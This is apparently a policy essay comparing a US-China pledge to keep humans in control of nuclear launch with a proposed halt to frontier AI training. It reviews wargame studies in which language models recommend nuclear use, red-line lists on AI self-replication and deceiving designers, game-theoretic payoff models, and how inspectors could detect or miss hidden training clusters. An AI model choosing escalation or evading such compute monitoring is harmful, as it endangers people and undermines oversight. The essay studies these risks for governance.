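| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
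| Payne, with deadline | Lead a state that loses if time runs out | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move, where launching wins | 93–100% of runs |

Smaller changes also had large effects. In runs where it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time with an English prompt and never with the same prompt in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, the models together chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. A model's five runs of the same escalation prompt all gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

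This is good evidence about judgement. An officer who asks a model for advice in a crisis may get an answer that depends on chance or on the language of the question, and will usually see only that answer. This would be a reason to keep such models away from nuclear advice, or at least to test the exact system an armed force plans to install, with its prompts, documents and tools, as Jensen and colleagues recommend.

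A halt trigger needs a numerical threshold. If a rule stopped training when a model picked nuclear options in more than 20% of crisis scenarios, the Chinese model GLM would have triggered a halt at 23%, while ERNIE, also Chinese, would have passed at 8%. But nobody knows whether 8% is too high or 23% too low, because the benchmark has no correct answers and no human results for comparison. Some of the variation between countries may also reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. OpenAI's cyber tests on Astra did not have this problem, because an exploit either works or fails.

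A developer could also get under the limit without changing the training run. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the conflict-free scenario from 2024 with a small open model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. The paper takes this as a reason not to restrict the use of language models in national security, but ten runs per setting of one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion. The result does show that the score depends on both the model and its instructions, while a trigger for training would have to attribute it to the model alone.

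Even a reliable test of restraint could mislead. A model that never recommended nuclear use would pass, but a general staff would also feel safest connecting that model to its launch system, so a model with a better score would put the pledge at greater risk.

### Two lists of red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The campaign's examples distinguish forbidden uses, which concern what people do with AI, from forbidden behaviours, which concern what AI systems do themselves. They list delegating nuclear launch authority, or critical command decisions, to an AI system as a use, and note that the United States and China have already agreed on the principle. Under behaviours, they include systems that copy or significantly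 improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had produced a different kind of list in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The list set five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking undue power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, and deceiving their designers or regulators about their ability to do any of these. It does not include nuclear command. The scientists mention nuclear war only to cite the Cold War cooperation that helped to avert it as a precedent.

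The Beijing signatories wrote most of their red lines as limits on what a system should be able to do, and they wanted developers to prove that their systems stayed within those limits. A developer can attempt such a proof by giving a model tools and a sealed-off network and testing whether it copies itself. A nuclear item in the same form would read "no AI system should be able to launch nuclear weapons". A developer could truthfully certify that of every model it has trained, because no model comes with a connection to a missile, but the certificate would offer no assurance once a government built that connection. The scientists did not explain why they left out nuclear command, and it may have been outside the scope of the meeting. The list best suited to setting conditions on training did not include the item that the two governments adopted eight months later.

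### "Nuclear" in company frameworks

When AI companies mention nuclear weapons in their safety frameworks, they mean help with building a weapon, as in OpenAI's framework. These mentions can be mistaken for an existing nuclear trigger for training. The word "nuclear" usually appears as part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors.

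The nuclear safeguards in AI companies' frameworks are meant to stop people who do not have a bomb from getting one, while launch authority concerns governments that already have hundreds. A model could fail every question about bomb design and still pass on a launch order, as the electronics in the Soviet Perimeter system could. Another model might know enough physics to alarm testers but have no access to a missile because nobody had given it any. If a company paused training after a nuclear finding under its framework, it would be responding to a proliferation risk, and the pause would not change how secure the pledge against AI launch authority is.

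### Temptation and advice

The best objection to treating launch authority and capability as separate is that capability may affect authority indirectly, and there is evidence for this. Better models make delegation more tempting, because a general who would never trust a crude program might trust one with an excellent record. Their advice is also more influential, so the human decision counts for less.

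Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, reports that the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, fears that a president with minutes to respond could receive a menu of counter-attacks devised by algorithms and defer to it because of automation bias. Rivera and colleagues raised the same worry in 2024. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a case outside nuclear command in which a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China, even though no machine had authority over anything. This happened in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

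Capability could then serve as a proxy, as blood alcohol does for crash risk. A legal limit on blood alcohol works because researchers have measured how crash risk rises with it, and legislators can choose a point on that curve. A capability threshold for launch authority would need a similar curve, showing how likely governments are to delegate that authority at each level of capability.

There are too few cases to link a machine's level of ability to a state's decision to give it launch authority. No state is known to have given a machine the final decision to launch, with one exception if Korobushin's account is correct. Perimeter was built when computers had very little ability, and its designers were responding to the accuracy and flight time of American missiles. Computers have improved greatly since then, while the stated policies of nuclear powers have moved away from delegation.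 Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. In its report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States repeated its 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop, even as AI became part of Strategic Command's daily work. Governments may build systems that contradict their stated policies, and the Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, but the public record gives no reason to expect delegation at any particular level of ability.

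The influence of advice is easier to measure. Researchers could give officers a model that is sometimes wrong and count how often they reject its mistakes. But the result would also depend on the officers, the time they had and whether they could consult a second source. The danger also might not rise steadily as models improve. Suppose the weakest of three hypothetical models gives wrong advice 20% of the time, and its users, who distrust it, catch 90% of the errors, so 2% of its recommendations lead to a wrong decision. A better model is wrong 2% of the time, but its users trust it more and catch only 10% of the errors, which leaves 1.8%. The best is wrong 0.2% of the time, and even if its users catch only 5% of the errors, wrong decisions fall to about 0.2%. Trust rises with each model, but the danger per recommendation barely changes between the first two and then drops sharply. The total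 danger could still grow if commanders consulted the best model far more often or on far graver questions, but that depends on how they use it.

A halt to training would also come too late to remove the temptation to give AI launch authority. Models that can summarise intelligence and draft options for a commander already exist, and a government would still have them after it stopped all training.

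The objection is right that the pledge protects people less as models improve. The natural response is to restrict the software that shapes what leaders see. Kimball proposes that algorithms used for early warning and launch systems remain physically disconnected from launch authority, and that armed forces not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans. Both rules would apply equally to weak and strong models, and a government could adopt them without any company changing what it trains.

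## Why the pledge costs little and a halt costs much

Governments would also give up much less under the human-control pledge than under a halt to training. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to want a machine that can order a nuclear launch, so both lose little by promising not to have one. But both want better models, which a halt would deny them for as long as it lasted.

### Depth

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They suspected that states mostly keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations, because they choose treaties that are easy to keep. Other scholars had concluded from the same compliance that enforcement matters little. The paper compares this to a school board member who decides that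 rehearsals are useless because cutting them did not increase the mistakes at a district's concerts, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

Some arms control treaties are easy to comply with because they require little change. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited Soviet and American launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, roughly as both sides had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious and had the worst compliance record in arms control. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some late Cold War treaties made real cuts with little enforcement. But the Soviet Union was about to collapse, so it is hard to know what it would have built without them.

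They also calculated how much punishment a deeper agreement needs. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. A 5% cut holds if each country responds to cheating by restoring its tariffs for two periods, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts get deeper.

The public evidence suggests that the pledge requires very little of either country beyond what it would have done anyway. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in Lima that the pledge did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he listed AI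 among the areas "where our interests align".

Two years later, Bessent said that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition". The Straits Times reports that in the same interview he argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The administration could make the pledge and tighten those restrictions in the same week because the pledge does not affect who builds the better model.

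A halt would require both countries to give up much more than the pledge would. OpenAI resumed training soon after both of its 2026 pauses, so training would continue without an agreement. In China, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field) with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, a ban only on superintelligence would require less of China than of the United States. A halt trigger set near the level of current models would probably still stop work that companies in both countries intend to do.

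### Coordination, collaboration and harmony

Depth is how much an agreement requires of states, but whether they need to monitor each other depends on what each would gain by cheating. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) gives two reasons why self-interested states bind themselves to rules. One is that they sometimes want to avoid the same outcome, such as a collision, and have several ways to do so. They then only need to agree on one, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road or airlines use English for air traffic control. Stein calls this coordination, and it is self-enforcing because a driver who switches sides endangers themselves as well as others.

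In other cases, each state gains by cheating while the others comply, but all are worse off if everyone cheats than if everyone complies. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Stein calls the remedy collaboration. The parties must define cheating, and each must be able to spot it immediately.

The pledge looks like coordination but may be even easier. Stein also describes cases in which each state has a best course of action whatever the others do, and all are content with the result. He thought these cases needed no rules, and Keohane calls them harmony in *After Hegemony* (1984). A pledge can still be useful in such cases, since each government learns from it what the other prefers, but neither needs it to behave well.

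### A game about delegation

Whether the pledge is a case of harmony depends on what a state would gain by delegating its launch decision to a machine. Suppose that it gains 1 unit from faster decisions and loses 5 to the risk of an accidental nuclear war, and that its rival also loses 5. These numbers, like those in the other examples below, are invented to show the logic. The payoffs to one state are then:

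| | Rival keeps human control | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps human control | 0 | −5 |
| State delegates | −4 | −9 |

A state's payoff is 4 higher if it keeps human control, whatever its rival does. If the rival delegates launch authority to AI, the state is worse off, but delegating in reply would lower its payoff further, from −5 to −9. The state therefore has no reason to cheat and does not need to inspect its rival before deciding what to do.

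This holds only while the gain in speed is smaller than the state's own accident loss of 5. If the gain exceeds 5, delegating is better whatever the rival does. With a gain of 7, a state that delegates alone gets 2, but if both delegate, each gets 7 − 5 − 5 = −3, which is worse than the 0 they would get by keeping people in charge. The pledge would then be a deep agreement that both sides had a reason to break. More reliable machines could produce the same result by making accidents rarer. With a gain of 1, the dilemma begins once the accident loss falls below 1.

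Fear of a first strike on a country's leaders could make the gain that large. A government that expects its leaders to die before they can respond may value a machine that retaliates without them, and a similar fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive an attack, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to such weapons so that neither would be tempted to strike first. Katzke and Futerman (2025) suggest in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence might make these weapons vulnerable, which could increase the fear of a first strike. An unrestrained training race could therefore make delegation more valuable, so countries that give up little by making the pledge now could later give up a lot. China may be more exposed to this than the United States because it has fewer weapons and its no-first-use policy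 commits it to waiting until it suffers a nuclear attack.

The objection is sound, and Sullivan's assurance covered only the near future. But how much a government gives up by making the pledge depends on how much a machine would add to the best arrangement that keeps people in charge. Perimeter passed authority to officers in a bunker. Governments can also rely on submarines, designated successors and hardened communications, which provide much of the same protection. They therefore probably give up little by making the pledge today, though a country that lost confidence in its submarines might decide it was giving up more.

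The reported extension to major military actions may require states to give up more. In conventional war, speed often matters more and a single accident does less damage. If the gain from delegating is 3 and the accident loss is 2, each state does better by delegating, but when both do, each ends up at −1. An army that interpreted the extension strictly would give up an advantage that its rival might secretly keep. The wording Bessent reported avoids most of this loss, because almost any procedure satisfies a requirement that a human be "involved".

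### A game about training

Now suppose that the two governments have agreed to stop certain training once a model crosses a threshold, and a model has just crossed it. If both halt, each gets 0. A state that continues alone gains 5 from its lead, and the state that halted loses 4 by falling behind. If both continue, neither gains on the other. Any continued training also exposes both of them to a shared catastrophe, such as the loss of control over an AI system. Its expected cost to each state is k, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the damage. The payoffs to one state are:

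| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| State halts | 0 | −4 − k |
| State continues | 5 − k | −k |

With k = 2, a state that continues alone gets 3 and the state that halted gets −6. Continuing is better by 3 if the rival halts and by 4 if it doesn't. Both states therefore continue and get −2 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a halt would need what Stein calls collaboration.

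Repeating the choice can discourage cheating. Suppose the two states face it every year, and if one cheats, the other resumes training for good. Compared with complying, the cheater gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it is worse off by the third year. But Stein doubted that states can count on such repetition, because they can cease to exist and the stakes are usually high enough to make them fear exploitation. In AI training, there is also the risk that a year's head start would let a developer automate much of its research. It might then keep its lead permanently, and its rival's decision to resume training would do little to punish it.

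With k = 6, a lone continuer gets −1, so a state that is sure its rival will halt prefers to halt too. If the rival continues, the state prefers to continue, because halting brings −10 and continuing brings −6. This is an assurance game, in which each side halts only if it is sure enough that the other will. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of the race to include risks such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

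The switch comes at k = 5, where the shared danger equals the value of the lead. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, derived from surveys of AI researchers. At that risk, k = 2 means damage of about 13 units and k = 6 means damage of 40, or eight times the value of the lead. People disagree widely about both the probability and the damage. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates.

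A state also has to decide how far to trust its rival. If it believes that the rival will halt with probability p, halting is the better bet when

p ≥ 4 / (k − 1).

At k = 6, the state must be 80% confident. At k = 9, 50% is enough, and at k = 21, 20%. Katzke and Futerman conclude from the same relationship that verification could be "far from perfect" and still enable cooperation. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the way that fits their argument, are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for a state that races alone, and 0 for the state it leaves behind. With these payoffs, a state needs only 11% confidence. They are right that greater danger reduces the need for certainty, but how much verification is enough depends on values that nobody has measured. They also describe public promises as a relatively weak form of commitment, and doubt that any realistic commitment can outweigh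 a threat to a state's survival.

Shared fear therefore makes a halt possible, but the training game still differs from the delegation game. However large k is, a state that expects its rival to continue does better by 4 if it continues too, because halting alone would not reduce k. In the delegation game, a state can keep human control whatever it expects its rival to do.

Both countries also have to share the fear. If Beijing put k at 6 and Washington put it at 2, Washington would continue whatever Beijing did, and Beijing, expecting this, would continue too. In his November interview, Bessent said the danger came from Chinese models and the remedy was an American lead. That suggests he gives little weight to any risk the two countries share, although a few television remarks are weak evidence of what a government believes.

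### Halting alone

A state that thinks k is very large might halt even if its rival does not, provided that its own halt makes the catastrophe less likely. The simple game excludes this case because it assumes that the danger is the same whether one state trains or two. If one state's halt instead removes half of the shared risk, halting is better whatever the rival does once k exceeds 10. If it removes only a fifth, k must exceed 20. Above those levels, the training game resembles the delegation game.

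Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state carries none. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

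For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each is willing to pause if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

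The leading state has more reason to pause than the state behind it. If C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this result "Subversion". Bessent believes China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, this model implies that the United States has more reason than China to pause alone, which is the opposite of his policy.

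However, the paper's pause is much milder than a halt to training. A state that pauses still wins about 18% of the time against an equally capable state that races. If both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a stop, so a state that pauses alone appears to give up less than it would in a real halt. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its claim that governments increasingly fear a loss of control relies heavily on events from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order on AI safety that Biden signed and Trump later revoked.

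### Money, companies and rank

The payoffs so far leave out the money developers make along the way. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes these interim returns in its model. A developer can sell each new AI system long before anyone reaches superintelligence, so a halt would cost it revenue even if neither country gained on the other.

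Groups within a state also have different interests. To keep the pledge, a government gives orders to its own armed forces, which may not want to hand over the launch decision anyway. Companies and their investors would bear most of the cost of a halt, and they could lobby against it. Roussel and colleagues add that elections encourage governments to favour short-term gains over a country's long-term interest. They also expect more competitors to make a pause harder to sustain, and any country outside a US–Chinese agreement could become a competitor.

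The value of the lead and the size of k may not be independent either. Katzke and Futerman point out that governments would race only for a system powerful enough to overwhelm a rival's armed forces. Its abilities would probably have to grow very quickly to reach that level before anyone else caught up, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. On this argument, a government that justifies racing by the enormous value of the lead should also accept a large k.

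Concern about rank makes states less willing to halt. In *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice*, the opening chapter of the book that reprints his 1982 article, Stein is pessimistic about arms control because states in an arms race compete for relative advantage. A shared catastrophe does not affect that advantage, so in the training game a player that continues alone finishes 9 ahead of its rival whatever the value of k.

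Suppose a government values each point of lead over its rival at a fifth of a point of its own payoff. With k = 6, continuing alone is then worth −1 + 0.2 × 9 = 0.8, more than the 0 from a mutual halt. This turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The same government would still keep human control over nuclear launches, because delegating alone would put it only 1 point ahead, for a total of −4 + 0.2 = −3.8.

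## What inspectors would have to see

A halt to training depends on each government being confident that its rival has halted too, which requires evidence from inside the rival's data centres. The Lima pledge did not provide for inspections. If either government wanted to check compliance with the pledge, its inspectors would have to visit different buildings and look for different things than they would to verify a training halt.

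### Inside a launch system

To confirm that no machine can order a launch, an inspector would have to trace every route by which an order can reach a missile crew. The inspector would have to read the software that checks and forwards messages, confirm that the bunker computers run that same software, and learn which programs can produce a valid code. The inspector would also need to study the procedures, because a general can make human approval worthless without changing the software, for instance by telling crews to approve whatever appears on the screen within ten seconds. A single undisclosed route would break the pledge, so inspecting most of the system would prove very little.

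The findings would also go out of date quickly. The permission that lets a program send orders rather than just draft them may be one line in a settings file, which a technician could change soon after the inspectors left. Perimeter would have defeated an inspection even without such a change, because it was nearly dormant in peacetime. Permanent monitoring would help, but it would put foreigners or their sensors inside the command posts.

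No nuclear power is likely to let inspectors see how it approves a launch order. Inspectors who saw that would also learn where the bunkers are, how crews recognise a genuine message and which communication links would fail first. An enemy could use this information to kill the leadership before it responded, or to forge an order. Governments can offer less revealing evidence, such as published laws, descriptions of procedure and invitations to watch an exercise. Section 1638, for example, shows Beijing what Congress wants, but a government that planned to cheat could pass a similar law.

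### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse inspections even when an agreement would save both sides money. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another tries to monitor it. If the states care about the future almost as much as the present, a deal without inspectors survives when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

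Here λ is the chance that a period of secret effort succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves, which the cheater stands to lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new arms than if it were punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

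Coe and Vaynman study weapons programmes, but their model extends easily to launch authority. In the delegation game above, G is −4, so the right side is negative and the condition holds even if τ is zero. Coe and Vaynman set such cases aside as uninteresting, because a state that doesn't want to arm needs no deal to stop it. This is probably the main reason both governments accept the pledge unverified.

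Cheating on a training halt, by contrast, has an expected profit of 5 under the invented values λ = 0.2, G = 30, k = 1 and S = 10, and the deal survives only if τ is at least 0.375. If spies and satellites can achieve that, the states need no inspectors. Otherwise the suspected state has to admit inspectors, who may learn things unrelated to the agreement. If they learn too much, their government may prefer to exploit the knowledge rather than keep the deal. No deal is possible when the monitoring needed to make cheating unattractive exceeds what the inspected state can safely allow.

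Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. A nuclear power that honoured the human-control pledge would have similar reasons to keep inspectors out of its bunkers, so its refusal would not be evidence of a violation.

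Coe and Vaynman also compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Producing the material is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Turning it into weapons is quick and small in scale, could take place at many military bases, and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Training a frontier model resembles producing the material, and connecting a model to a launch network resembles turning it into weapons.

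If fear of a first strike made delegation attractive to a government, G would turn positive and its rival would want proof of compliance. But the same fear would make the government more protective of its command posts, and so less willing to let inspectors in.

Domestic politics may also have played a part. In a later book, Vaynman argues that states that had relied on informal understandings tend to adopt lightly monitored agreements when political change at home makes the future uncertain. Lima loosely fits this pattern because Biden had about two months left in office.

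### The size of a training run

The NVIDIA H100 is the chip that most proposals use as their unit of computing capacity. It can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format common in AI, and a training run might make useful work of about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of a large frontier model in the mid-2020s, then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

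or 100,000 chips for 29 days. At about a kilowatt per chip, the site would draw 100 megawatts (MW) and use some 70 gigawatt-hours over the month. A developer needs a very large building, a grid connection, cooling equipment and a delivery of chips from one of very few manufacturers, and each of these leaves traces that outsiders can look for.

A machine that relays a launch order needs almost none of the hardware used for frontier training. The rule in Perimeter had four yes-or-no conditions. Even a language model with 100 billion parameters would fit in the memory of three H100 chips. Such a model performs about 200 billion operations for each token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Reading a short situation report and writing an order, 1,000 tokens in all, would take 2 × 10^14 operations. That would take one H100 half a second at training efficiency,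 and somewhat longer in practice because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 500 billion times larger.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has published one of the most detailed plans for verifying a halt. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper came out in November 2025 and has since been revised.

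The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. It prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 FLOP and those limits, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

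These ceilings are low. The 10^26 run would exceed the main ceiling a hundredfold, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times that ceiling. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

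Most of the verification concerns AI chips. Each country would have 120 days to place in declared facilities every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would then update a register of those clusters every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to installation. This is plausible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips, although Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

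Inspectors at the declared sites would check what the chips were doing by watching in person and on camera, and by measuring power use and network traffic. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training involves far more communication between chips than inference, the running of a finished model, so slow connections would make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

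Limits on compute alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Their draft therefore also restricts research that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and rely on whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes this more feasible than it sounds, but new ideas don't need a power supply that inspectors could look for, and people can carry them across borders in their heads.

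*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code and data on monitored clusters for forbidden methods. This could catch a developer who tested an idea on a few hidden chips and then applied it in a large declared data centre, but not one who did both in secret.

### Hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for AI agreements, including MIRI's, and asked at what scale enforcement would break down. They expect inspectors to be able to control known chips and track new ones. Inspectors are most likely to fail at finding hidden chips, because small data centres look like other buildings.

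The table gives their account of each size of facility and how long a facility of that size would need for three training runs, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

| H100s | Power | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | Very hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9.5 months | 3 days | 7 hours | Unusually large cooling plant |
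| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | 3 days | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 9.5 months | 29 days | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A developer that wants to finish a 10^26 run quickly needs a site that satellites can find. But it could break MIRI's main limit with only 1,000 chips running for a month, and MIRI's limit on further training with 100. A treaty with lower limits forbids more but is harder to verify, and MIRI's limits are so low that verification would depend heavily on informants and domestic police.

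The evidence on what satellites can detect is thin. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their estimate rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that nobody could rule out a state deliberately hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

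Counting chips helps limit the danger. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace all but roughly a million of the rest. A government could hardly hide a million chips in one place, because they would need about a gigawatt of power, but 1% of them would be enough to fill a 10,000-chip site.

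Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles and what should happen after inspectors find a violation. They also assume that each country enforces the rules properly at home, and they do not work out how the United States and China would check each other, which is most of the problem for a halt between the two.

### Chips that inspectors can reach

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. One method is for the developer to log its work in segments and for inspectors to rerun a sample. If 1% of the segments contain forbidden work and inspectors repeat 300 random segments exactly, the chance that they hit at least one bad segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This works only if the log covers everything the chips did.

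*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to address incomplete logs by recording all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors could compare the recording with the developer's declarations. The method explicitly excludes undeclared computers, so it would not help inspectors find hidden chips.

Physical inspection is ready for use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The same paper cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The top level, which aims to detect active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Yet two rivals would probably want that level of audit in a halt agreement.

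Less intrusive checks tend to be newer and reveal less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to confirm a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Export enforcement could test such methods early, but knowing a chip's location would not tell inspectors what it is computing.

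Inspections of data centres would expose other secrets too. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the military form from the civilian one and how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Nuclear plants can serve either purpose, but states have let inspectors in because the plants reveal little about the rest of their military power. When a technology's military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart and it is in use everywhere, checking compliance takes intrusive inspections that expose too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". States have reached almost no agreements on technologies in this zone, and they expect military AI to be one of them.

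A limit on compute applies to every large run whatever its purpose, so inspectors need not tell a military model from a civilian one, but it also restricts civilian work. Inspections could still expose confidential material, because a data centre may hold customers' files, trade secrets, valuable model weights and government work. MIRI's draft allows lighter access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may find this unfair. Lighter access would also give a government an obvious place to hide a run.

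For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour instead of capability. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly separates capabilities that states can monitor well enough to limit from behaviours that they should avoid. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that, under rules on behaviour, others can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. The human-control pledge is a rule on behaviour, and the first visible sign of a breach might be a nuclear launch. Even then, outsiders might be unable to tell whether a person or a machine had given the order.

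### Adding a capability threshold

MIRI's limits use compute as a proxy for ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the run. Their draft contains the beginnings of a capability trigger. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of a partly trained model during a monitored run and pause the run if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". It could also test new models to adjust the compute limits. The draft does not specify the tests or how bad a result would have to be.

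A proper threshold would require regular access to the model. Inspectors would need a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, along with tools and enough computing time for it to attempt long tasks. The weights could stay in the developer's building. The two governments would also have to agree on the tests and keep them out of the training data. OpenAI was not sure it had kept its tests out of Astra's training data, even though it was testing its own model.

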